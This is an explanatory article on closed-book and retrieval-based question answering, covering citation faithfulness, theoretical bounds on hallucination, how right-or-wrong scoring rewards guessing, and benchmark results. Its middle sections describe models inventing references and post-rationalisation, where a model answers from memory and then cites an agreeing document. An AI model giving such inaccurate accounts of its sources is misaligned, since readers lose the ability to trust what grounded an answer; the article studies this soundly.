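# Closed-book question answering, retrieved evidence and trust

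## Closed-book answers, retrieved evidence and what trust requires

In open-domain question answering, a system answers ordinary-language questions on almost any subject without being told which document contains the answer. A retrieval-based system searches a collection of documents when the question arrives and answers using the results. A closed-book system receives only the question and answers from parametric memory, which is whatever a language model can reproduce from the numerical weights learned in training. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) compares the two to students taking an exam with and without their books.

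The models they tested are small compared with current ones, but both designs are still in use. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, give a chat assistant with web search switched off as an example of a closed-book system. With search on, the same assistant can list pages with its answer for the reader to open. How much that should raise the reader's trust depends on what connects the pages to the answer.

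### How a closed-book model learns to answer

Roberts and colleagues use the example of asking when Franklin D. Roosevelt was born. Their model was T5, a Google system in which an encoder reads the input text and a decoder writes the output text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

T5 is first pre-trained on a large body of web text. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) describes the basic procedure. A program removes 15% of the tokens at random and replaces each unbroken run of removed tokens with a distinct marker. The model must then produce the missing text. For example, if the program removes "for inviting" and "last" from "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week", the correct output is those two fragments, each with its marker. Leaving out the rest of the sentence saves computation.

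BART, a model from Facebook AI, is trained to reconstruct a complete document from a damaged copy. In *BART*, Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) shuffled each document's sentences and replaced spans of text, 30% of the tokens in all, with masks. Each span is replaced by a single mask, whatever its length, so the model also has to predict how much text is missing.

In both cases training adjusts the weights to lower the same kind of loss, −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where x is the damaged text and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the correct output. The loss falls as the model gives the right token a higher probability. Facts enter the weights because they help the model predict these tokens. A model that has learned something about Roosevelt, for example, will be better at filling gaps in sentences about him. But the loss has no separate term for any particular fact, and Roberts and colleagues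 note that the model is not guaranteed to learn one. They got markedly better results when they continued pre-training on Wikipedia sentences with only names and dates blanked out, a method called salient span masking.

Fine-tuning trains the pre-trained model to answer questions. Each training example has a question as the input and the literal text of its answer as the target. Roberts and colleagues supplied no passage during fine-tuning or at test time. They trained for 20,000 steps, but accuracy on held-out questions typically levelled off after a few hundred, which suggests that fine-tuning mostly taught the model to answer in the required form using what it had already learned. Given the Roosevelt question, the model picks the most likely token at each step until the answer is complete. It does the same for a question about someone absent from its training data, and the two answers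 look much alike.

That output is a short string with no record of its origin. It may come from pre-training, from the question-answer pairs, or from a guess based on the question's wording. Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, fine-tuned BART on questions of this sort and examined 609 that it had answered correctly from the WebQuestions dataset. For 604 of them, the answer also appeared among the training answers. The overlap does not prove copying, because popular answers recur in any such dataset, but it leaves little evidence that the model was using knowledge from pre-training.

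Some researchers have tried to trace a model's answers to their sources from outside the model. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that searches a model's entire training data for word-for-word matches with its output. It needs access to that data, which many developers keep private, and a match shows only where the model may have picked up the wording. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, looked for causes instead. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters and estimated which of its 365 million training passages had made it more likely to give a particular answer. To check the estimates, they trained the finished model for one more step on a passage and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. Passages chosen by their influence method raised it over 2.5 times as much as passages found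 by keyword search, even though keyword search was much better at finding passages that contained the fact.

In one example of this gap, the model correctly completed a sentence saying that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. The training passage ranked as most influential was about a different Alemayehu, a professor of political science in California. The model may have inferred the Ethiopian capital from an Ethiopian first name. Influential passages were more likely to contain the fact itself in larger and longer-trained models, but the overlap was never complete. A remembered answer may therefore have no single source to cite.

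A closed-book model can give a citation when a user asks for one, but it generates both the citation and the answer from its weights. Huang and colleagues cite earlier measurements that found 86% of such references were invented, and up to 91.4% in one study. Their own experiments show that specialised training can improve citation from memory, which ordinary pre-training does not teach.

Roberts and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that they could not explain how their model's weights hold what it has learned, and that it makes up plausible answers when it is uncertain. They contrasted the model with systems that look things up, which usually give some indication of what they consulted.

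### How a retrieval-based system answers

A retrieval-based system starts with a collection prepared in advance. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) split the December 2018 English Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words each. No model can read all of that for every question, so a retriever first selects some passages, typically between 5 and 100.

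The older kind of retriever matches terms. BM25, the standard method, scores a passage by the query words that occur in it and weights rare words more heavily than common ones. For the Roosevelt question, it would favour passages containing "Franklin", "Roosevelt" and "born". BM25 does badly when the question and the passage use different words for the same thing. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, where the useful passage has the word "villain".

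A dense retriever gets round this by comparing vectors, which are lists of numbers (768 of them, in this case). One neural network, E_Q, turns the question q into a vector, and another, E_P, does the same for each passage p. The similarity of the two is their dot product:

sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

Training raises this number for a question paired with a passage that answers it, and lowers it for passages that do not, including near misses that share most of the question's words. The system can store the passage vectors in an index, so at question time it computes one new vector and looks up its nearest neighbours. On real search queries, the dense retriever put a passage containing the answer among its first 20 for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. BM25 did better on SQuAD, a dataset where people wrote the questions while looking at the passage and so tended to reuse its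 words.

The question and the selected passages then go to a reader. An extractive reader marks a span of words in one of the passages and returns it as the answer. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a generative model writes the answer freely with the passages added to its input. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, combined the dense retriever with BART. In one version of their system the probability of an answer is a weighted sum over the retrieved passages:

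P(answer | question) ≈ Σ P(passage | question) × P(answer | question, passage)

An answer scores well if it is likely given passages that the retriever ranks highly. The system can then show supporting facts, the sentences or passages it offers as evidence. For the Roosevelt question, that might be the opening of his Wikipedia article, where a reader can look for the date.

BART still has its parametric memory in this arrangement. The generator in a RAG system is a closed-book model that also receives retrieved text, and the formula doesn't require its answer to come from that text.

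### The test questions and how researchers mark them

Four sets of questions recur in research on both designs. They differ in who asked the questions and why.

*Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) consists of queries that people typed into Google. Annotators looked for the answer on a Wikipedia page from the search results and marked a longer passage and, where possible, a short answer. Closed-book tests normally use only the questions with short answers of at most five tokens. *Semantic Parsing on Freebase from Question-Answer Pairs* (Berant, Chou and colleagues, 2013) introduced WebQuestions, which takes its questions from Google's search suggestions and its answers from Freebase, a database of facts. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) has 95,000 question-answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts, with documents gathered separately as evidence.

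Trivia writers know the answer before they write the question. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) point out in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* that the wording therefore often contains hints that someone seeking the answer would not have included.

PopQA addresses a different bias. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) found that questions in the usual datasets mostly concern well-known subjects, which a model is most likely to have memorised. They built PopQA by fitting facts from the public database Wikidata into templates to generate 14,000 questions, and recorded how many people view each subject's Wikipedia page. This lets researchers compare a model's accuracy on famous and obscure subjects.

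Answers are usually scored by exact match. A program converts the system's answer and the reference answers to lower case, then removes punctuation, the words "a", "an" and "the", and extra spaces. The answer scores 1 if it is now identical to any reference and 0 otherwise. The measure goes back to *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), and *BOS Summary* (2026) still uses the same rules.

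Exact match is easy to compute and consistent, but it penalizes small differences in wording. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one person's answers against other people's, humans reached only 77.0% exact match, mostly because some had included inessential words. For example, "movement of the monsoon trough" scores 0 against "monsoon trough". F1 gives partial credit by combining precision (P, the share of the answer's words that are in the reference) with recall (R, the share of the reference's words that are in the answer), as 2PR/(P + R). Ignoring "the", precision in this example is 2/4 and recall is 2/2, so F1 is about 0.67. PopQA uses a looser rule, accepting any output that contains a reference answer.

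All these scores compare one string with another. They approximate whether the answer is true, and they take no account of the evidence.

### Truth, support and use

When a system gives an answer with a passage, a reader can ask whether the answer is true, whether the passage supports it, and whether the model used the passage to produce it. Any combination of yes and no is possible, but people often treat these as one question because ideally the answer to all three is yes.

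Suppose a bridge in an imaginary town opened in 1931, and someone asks three systems what year it opened. Each system retrieves one passage and cites it.

| Passage cited | Answer | True? | Supported? | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The bridge opened in 1913" (a misprint) | 1913 | No | Yes | Yes |
| "The county held its 1931 fair beside the bridge" | 1931 | Yes | No | Yes |
| "The bridge opened in 1931" | 1931, from parametric memory | Yes | Yes | No |

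In the misprint case, the system works as intended and the error is in the source. Retrieval carries errors from its collection into the answer, even when the cited source supports it.

In the example of the fair, the system took a year from a passage about something else and happened to be right. Real collections contain many passages that include the right answer by coincidence. Lee and colleagues give the example of a question asking how many districts there are in Alabama, with the answer "seven". One passage describes the state's seven congressional districts, while another lists Alabama as one of seven states with a certain tax on food. A retrieval score that only checks for the answer string counts both as successes.

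The last case is the hardest to detect, because the output is the same as if the system had taken its answer from the passage. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use the term post-rationalisation for cases where the model answers from parametric memory and then attaches a document that agrees. They define citation faithfulness as requiring that the cited document both support the claim and help cause the model to make it. The original RAG experiments showed a sign of the problem. Lewis, Perez and colleagues' system got 11.8% of Natural Questions items right when no retrieved passage contained the answer, where an extractive reader would have scored zero. Memory may not account for the whole figure, since some of those passages may have held useful clues.

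Truth, support and use require different checks. To check whether an answer is true, the reader needs a reliable source outside the system. To check whether the passage supports the answer, the reader only needs to read the passage carefully. The text doesn't show whether the system used the passage, so checking that requires changing or removing the passage and seeing whether the answer changes. A closed-book answer comes with no passage, so the reader can check only whether it is true, and needs an outside source to do so.

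### Plausible and faithful explanations

The gap between support and use is an example of a more general distinction between plausible and faithful explanations of a model's output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. A cited passage that supports an answer is a plausible explanation of it, but whether it is also a faithful one depends on whether the model used the passage to produce the answer.

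Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge by inspection whether an explanation is faithful to how a model decided, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Showing that explanations improve people's decisions does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights input words as the supposed reasons for its output, choosing random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the outputs with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model decided. Similarly, if a system tended to attach better passages to its correct answers, readers would benefit from the citations even if the model had ignored every passage.

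Tests of faithfulness therefore intervene on the model. A common test erases the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and checks whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail such tests somewhere, and propose asking how faithful an explanation is for particular models and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. These tests measure faithfulness only indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, since different proxies can lead to different conclusions.

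For simple facts, it may not matter to a reader whether the model used the retrieved document. Someone who wants Roosevelt's date of birth and finds it in a sound encyclopedia article has what they need either way. Wallat and colleagues argue that it matters more in fields such as law and medicine, where the documents are complex and a reader may be unable to confirm quickly that a passage supports the claim. The reader then relies on the assumption that the system worked from the documents. Use also matters when the documents change. If an editor corrects the misprint about the bridge, a system that answers from the passage will give the new date the next time someone asks, while a system that answers from memory may go on giving the old one.

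## Why a model answering from memory makes errors: the theoretical results

A closed-book model can repeat mistakes from its training data, but it can also produce new ones. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model whose output matches the statistics of its training text must produce some kinds of plausible falsehood, called hallucinations, at a predictable rate, even if everything in that text is true. The proof concerns base models, which have been through pre-training but not the later training that makes them more truthful.

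### Arbitrary facts and calibrated models

The result applies to arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. Kalai and Vempala's example is that Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. If the training text doesn't mention that lunch, a model cannot infer from the rest of the text whether it happened. The same is true of birthdays. But the statement 572 < 120523 follows from rules of arithmetic that a model can learn, so there is no statistical reason for it to get such statements wrong.

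The other condition is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they predict a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala extend the idea to generated text. A model is calibrated if all the statements it generates with a given probability have, on average, that same probability in real text. This is a weak requirement, because a model that gave every possible statement the same probability would meet it without having any information about which statements are true.

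Pre-training pushes models towards calibration. Let A be the statements that a model generates with more than some threshold probability. Suppose the model produces statements from A with total probability p̂(A), while in real text their total probability is p(A). Now multiply the model's probabilities for A by 1 + α and rescale everything to add up to 1. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, show that the training loss becomes

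loss(α) = loss(0) + log(1 + α p̂(A)) − p(A) log(1 + α)

At α = 0, the slope of the loss is p̂(A) − p(A). If p̂(A) and p(A) differ, a small change in α would lower the loss, so a model that has reached a minimum should have little gap between them.

### Facts that appear only once

Facts that were not in the training data keep appearing in real text, so a calibrated model has to give some probability to statements it was not trained on. The missing mass is the probability that the next fact drawn from the source will be new. Alan Turing estimated it by the share of samples that occur exactly once. If we remove one training example at random, it is absent from the remaining examples only if it occurred once. The next example drawn is in much the same position as the one removed, so it is about as likely to be new. Kalai and Vempala call this share the monofact rate, and later work calls it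 the singleton rate.

For example, suppose 1,000 training statements each give one person's birthday. Eight hundred are about 100 famous people, with eight statements each, and the other 200 are about people mentioned only once. The singleton rate is the share of statements about people mentioned only once, which is 200/1,000, or 20%. It is different from the share of people mentioned only once, which is 200/300, or two-thirds. By Turing's estimate, about 200 of the next 1,000 statements will be about people missing from the training data.

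A calibrated model will therefore produce unseen birthdays about 20% of the time. It has no way to tell which of 365 dates is right for a person it has never read about, so almost all of these will be wrong. Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound, which holds with 99% probability, is

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. The third term is tiny for facts like the tuna sandwich, because there are vastly more possible lunches than real ones. For birthdays there are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, which makes the term 0.82 and the bound useless. A later theorem fixes this.

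Kalai and Vempala also show that the bound cannot be made much higher in general. They construct a model that memorises the training facts and otherwise picks unseen statements at random. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is no higher than the monofact rate.

### From judging answers to generating them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to models that receive questions and can reply "I don't know". The proof compares generating answers with an easier task, judging whether a given answer is valid. A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

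Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements, drawn as in the training data, and half are false statements picked uniformly at random. Any language model can be used to take it. Count a statement as judged valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. Then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_iiv is the share of test items it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the gap between p̂(A) and p(A) at this threshold.

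The factor of 2 comes from comparing the two kinds of misjudgement with what the model generates:

- A false statement above the threshold makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, at least twice as much.
- True statements below the threshold make up half as much of the test as they do of real text. If the model is calibrated, it generates statements below the threshold about as often as they occur in real text. Valid ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of this output, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be false.

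When people are missing from the training data, a model can judge whether a birthday given for them is correct no better than chance. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves this. Training cannot depend on birthdays that the data leave out, so the proof can treat them as drawn at random after training. Whichever dates the model accepts, its expected error on these people is one half. In the example, they make up 20% of cases, so the model misjudges at least about 10% of the test. Doubling that gives a lower bound of about 20% on the rate of errors in the answers it generates.

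The full theorem for arbitrary facts, again with 99% probability, is

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c (364 for a birthday) and N is the number of training examples. With N = 1,000 the third term is about 2.4, so the theorem guarantees nothing and the 20% is only an estimate. With 100 million statements in the same proportions, the term falls to about 0.015, and a perfectly calibrated model must get at least 18% of questions wrong. A calibrated model can also come close to this minimum. If it memorises every birthday it has seen and picks a random date for everyone else, it will be wrong about 20% × 364/365 of the time, or roughly 199 times in 1,000.

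### What the theorems assume

Both theorems assume that the training data contain no errors and are drawn independently from an unchanging source. Kalai and Vempala also assume that each document contains at most one fact, that falsehoods far outnumber facts, and that after training all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They call this last condition regularity and also prove a weaker bound that allows limited departures from it. Kalai and colleagues instead assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, with only one way to write it. Their training data consist of questions and answers, and they assume that the test questions come from the same distribution. They call this last assumption unrealistic but expect more errors when it fails. Kalai and Vempala are less sure how departures from their model would affect errors,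 and say that real text with several facts per document might reduce hallucination.

The theorems explain why models rarely get capital cities wrong, since every capital appears many times in training data, but not why models invented references so often in the measurements cited earlier. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so most publications should appear in the data more than once. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store them all. If so, the model fails to retain a fact that was in its data, an error the singleton rate would not predict.

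### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Developers can train a base model further so that it says "I don't know" more often. Kalai and colleagues also argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including abstention, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. For example, a model that guesses the birthdays of 200 people it knows nothing about will average about 0.5 correct answers and more than 199 errors, but its expected score is still higher than if it had abstained every time.

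OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. It also gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Ranking by accuracy alone would favor the older model o4-mini, which answered 24% correctly, over GPT-5-thinking-mini, which answered 22% correctly. But o4-mini answered 75% incorrectly, while GPT-5-thinking-mini answered only 26% incorrectly because it abstained on the rest.

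The remedy they propose is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs k points. A model with probability c of being right has an expected score of

c − (1 − c)k

The expected score is positive when c > k/(1 + k). To make the model answer only when its confidence is above a threshold t, we set k/(1 + k) = t, which gives k = t/(1 − t). The expected score is then (c − t)/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when c > t.

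At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives 2.) A model with 80% confidence in its answer should give it, because the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. At 60% confidence the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining both have an expected score of 0. A random guess at a birthday would lose almost 3 points on average.

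Kalai and colleagues tried this with four leading models from late 2025. As a safeguard against errors, they had each model answer every SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. With a stated penalty of 1 point per error, the safeguard raised every model's score, and GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but still far too rarely. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

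The experiment shows that accuracy scores can make a useful safeguard look harmful. It did not test whether different benchmarks would lead developers to build models that guess less. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question.

### How abstention escapes the bounds

Kalai and colleagues disagree with commentators who have taken these results to mean that hallucination is inevitable. They point out that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by combining a question-and-answer database with a calculator and having it output "I don't know" for everything else.

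In the birthday example, a model could avoid all errors by recalling every birthday in its training data and abstaining on everyone else. It would not be calibrated in the theorem's sense, because real text gives a date for the unseen people, who make up 20% of cases, and the model never does. δ is then about 0.2, which cancels out the singleton rate and leaves a lower bound of zero on the error rate.

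Adding examples of "I don't know" to the pre-training data would not be enough. A calibrated model would learn how often "I don't know" appears in the text and keep guessing the rest of the time. To abstain on the questions it can't answer, it needs some ability to recognise them. How well real models do this has to be measured.

Poor calibration is not enough to prevent errors either. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, studied a model's "innovation rate", the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions about sparsity and regularity, almost everything new that a model produces will be false, whether or not the model is calibrated. If it spreads its probability over many unseen statements, most of them are false because falsehoods outnumber facts. If it concentrates on a few, it has no way to choose the true ones. Within this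 framework, a model can avoid errors entirely only by producing nothing new.

### Objections and tests

That conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that two of them make new statements likely to be false. Many real facts are not fully arbitrary. In the earlier example of Alemayehu Shumye, the model may have inferred a place of death from an Ethiopian first name. The regularity condition rules out such clues, but Kalai and Vempala concede that it may fail for facts that are even mildly systematic, and that a model might hallucinate less about people whose lunches are predictable.

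Das and Srivastava also point out that Kalai and Vempala's framework defines a fact as a statement that the source of the training data could produce. If the source is Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain counts as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues' later version avoids this by defining valid statements separately from the training distribution.

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They first used bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 film records sampled from a database and varied how often records repeated. Each record listed two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. The bound allows errors to rise more slowly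 than the monofact rate if miscalibration also rises, as it did here.

They then fine-tuned small T5 and GPT-2 models on invented biographies, and again found fewer hallucinations when fewer facts appeared only once. They also deliberately made some models overconfident by repeating a few training examples. In the smallest T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucinations by roughly 40%. The same treatment increased hallucinations in GPT-2, which improved only when the repetition came early.

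These experiments support the predicted direction, but not exact error rates. Miao and Kearns found that the size of the effect varied a lot between models and datasets, and they treat the bound as a qualitative guide. They also used artificial facts and small models. Outsiders can't easily run the same test on a commercial model, because they can't count how often each fact appears in its training data.

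### What calibration tells a reader

Suppose a calibrated model answers 100 questions and is 80% confident in each answer. A reader can expect about 20 errors but can't use the confidence score to find them, because it is the same for all 100 answers. The score does show that these answers are more likely to be right than answers given with 30% confidence, but most readers don't see it.

The reader needs information from outside the model to find the errors. Kalai and Vempala note that their argument doesn't apply when a model works from a supplied document, as in summarising or translating. A checker can then compare the output with the document and reject whatever the document doesn't support. They also see a case for having models consult a database of facts when answering, even one built entirely from the training data. But Kalai and colleagues warn that retrieval doesn't solve the scoring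 problem, because a model graded only on accuracy still does better by guessing when a search finds nothing useful.

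## How accurate closed-book answers are in benchmark tests

Benchmarks measure the errors that the theorems can only bound. But a benchmark score also depends on which questions the test contains and how it scores questions the model declines to answer.

### T5's scores in 2020

Roberts and colleagues tested T5 in four sizes, from 220 million to 11 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts). Larger models did better on all three sets of questions. The table gives exact-match scores as percentages.

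| T5 model | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million parameters | 25.9 | 27.9 | 23.8 |
| 770 million | 28.5 | 30.6 | 28.7 |
| 3 billion | 30.4 | 33.6 | 35.1 |
| 11 billion | 32.6 | 37.2 | 42.3 |
| 11 billion, with salient span masking | 34.8 | 40.8 | 51.0 |

Making the model 50 times larger added about 7 points on Natural Questions and 18 on TriviaQA. The last row shows the largest model after another 100,000 steps of pre-training with salient span masking, which blanks out only names and dates. This extra training improved the TriviaQA score more than increasing the model from 3 billion to 11 billion parameters did. How much a model can recall therefore depends on what its training emphasises as well as on its size.

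T5's original pre-training also included some tasks with human-written answers, such as reading comprehension. Roberts and colleagues repeated the tests with a version pre-trained only on unlabelled text, which did about as well. With salient span masking, this version scored 42.8% on WebQuestions, just ahead of the 42.4% scored by the best retrieval-based system in their comparison, but it was about 6 points behind that system on the other two datasets.

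Exact-match scoring underestimated these models' accuracy. Roberts and colleagues read 150 Natural Questions answers that the scoring program had marked wrong, and judged only 93 (62%) to be real errors. One real error was T5's answer of "confetti" when asked what the Ghost of Christmas Present sprinkles from his torch. The reference answer is "warmth".

Of the other 57 answers, 20 were right but worded differently from the reference, such as an actress's full name in place of "Kate Mulgrew". Another 20 were right but missing from the list of accepted answers. For example, T5 named a launch pad at the Kennedy Space Center when asked where the US launches space shuttles, but the only accepted answer was "Florida". The last 17 were for questions that had no definite answer without a date or a particular article. For example, T5 named James Brokenshire as Secretary of State for Northern Ireland,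 but the reference was Karen Bradley, who succeeded him.

After correcting for these cases, Roberts and colleagues estimated the model's accuracy on Natural Questions at 57.8%. They checked only the answers marked wrong, so the correction could only raise the score.

### Questions that repeat the training set

A test of knowledge should use questions that the model was not trained on. The standard datasets contain no exact duplicate questions, but their makers split them randomly into training and test sets, so a test question could still be a reworded training question.

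Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, measured how often test questions and their answers also appear in the training set. They used a program to compare answers and found that 58% to 72% of test questions, depending on the dataset, had an answer that also appeared in the training set. To find repeated questions, annotators compared 1,000 test questions from each dataset with up to 50 training questions each that had similar answers. Between 28% and 34% of the test questions meant the same as a training question. The team examined 100 of these matching pairs closely, and 81 differed by only a word or two. For example, the test question "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" matched the training question "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

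They then scored several systems separately on repeated questions, on new questions with an answer from the training set, and on questions whose answer was also new. These are the results for Natural Questions:

| System | All questions | Repeated question | New question, familiar answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion (closed-book) | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART (closed-book) | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
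| RAG (retrieval-based) | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| Nearest training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

Questions repeated from the training data make up about a third of the test, but they account for roughly 25 of T5's 36.6 points and about 23 of RAG's 44.5. T5 leads on these questions because it memorised the training pairs, which is little help with new questions.

The system in the last row has no general knowledge. It finds the training question most similar to the test question and returns that question's answer. It still scored slightly higher than BART on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and only a point lower on WebQuestions. This adds to the earlier doubt about how much BART's answers draw on pre-training. Wang and colleagues also found that 88.5% of BART's outputs on WebQuestions were answers from the training set, compared with only 59.3% of the correct answers.

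Accuracy also drops on new answers partly because those questions tend to be harder. Lewis and colleagues note that common answers, such as countries and public figures, are more likely to have appeared in training. It is safer to compare systems with each other on the new-answer questions, since they all face the same ones. RAG got more than twice as many of these right as T5.

On WebQuestions, however, T5 correctly answered 22.0% of the questions with new answers, about the same as RAG's 21.1%. T5 could not have copied these answers from the training pairs, so most of them probably came from pre-training.

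### Storing facts and using them

Wang and colleagues removed the passages from SQuAD and kept the questions and answers, to create a test in which memorised questions would be little help. Only about 1% of its test questions repeat a training question. BART answered 1.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 23% to 30% on the three usual datasets.

Some of the questions may have been unfair without the passages, because SQuAD's question writers could leave out context that a passage supplied. For example, one question asks for the UK's largest digital subscription television company without giving a year. But missing context cannot be the whole problem, because BART got only 1.8% right even after further pre-training on all the SQuAD passages.

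To see what BART had retained, Wang and colleagues gave it the same passages with the answers blanked out and had it restore the text. They counted an answer as restored only if the words after it were also right. The more passages they had trained it on, the fewer answers it restored:

| Passages in training | Answers restored |
|---|---|
| 20 | 87.3% |
| 547 | 66.3% |
| 1,094 | 34.3% |
| 6,020 | 3.9% |

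BART also had trouble using the facts it had stored. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BART that could fill in most of the blanks in a set of passages to answer questions about those passages. They still got most of the questions wrong, and the fine-tuning erased some of the stored facts. Having the model write out a related passage along with its answer helped.

BART is tiny by current standards, and larger models store far more facts. But even models released in 2025 can fail to produce a fact they have stored when asked for it, as described below.

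### Harder tests for newer models

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) describes Natural Questions and TriviaQA as saturated, meaning that they no longer distinguish well between the best models. OpenAI's SimpleQA, released in 2024, is harder, with 4,326 questions about mostly obscure facts. Haas and colleagues found wrong answers and a lot of repetition in it, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics and resolved conflicts between sources, which left 1,000 questions, such as which university gave David Hibbett his Bachelor of Arts degree.

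The marking is also more flexible than exact-match marking. A second language model compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Many numerical answers have an accepted range. For example, any figure from 8,199 to 8,365 counts as correct for the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019. A response that lists several candidates without choosing one counts as not attempted.

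Haas and colleagues ran the models without search or other tools. With tools, scores were nearly perfect, so the answers can be found, and most closed-book errors reflect the limits of the model's memory.

The main score is called F1, but it is not the word-overlap measure used for SQuAD. It combines accuracy over all questions (A) with accuracy over the questions attempted (C), as 2AC/(A + C). These are some of the results, as percentages:

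| Model | Accuracy | Questions attempted | Right when attempted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 98.9 | 55.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 94.6 | 53.8 | 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 35.5 | 54.1 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3 | 40.4 | 42.8 | 24.6 |

Claude Opus 4 has about a third of Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy and half its F1 score, mainly because it declined to answer nearly two-thirds of the test questions, while Gemini almost always gave an answer. When they do answer, the two models are right almost equally often, a little over 50% of the time. A user who gets no answer from Claude would at least know to look elsewhere.

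Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro reached 72.1% accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro also made 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on FACTS Parametric, the closed-book part of Google DeepMind's factuality tests.

Some models decline to answer far more often than others, which can distort comparisons of what they know. Epoch AI's page *SimpleQA Verified* reports that in the research group's own runs of the test, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2% when given only the question. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models that the test is "a guessing game" and asking for a single best guess. The models it retested had declined an average of 15% of questions before the change and declined under 1% after it.

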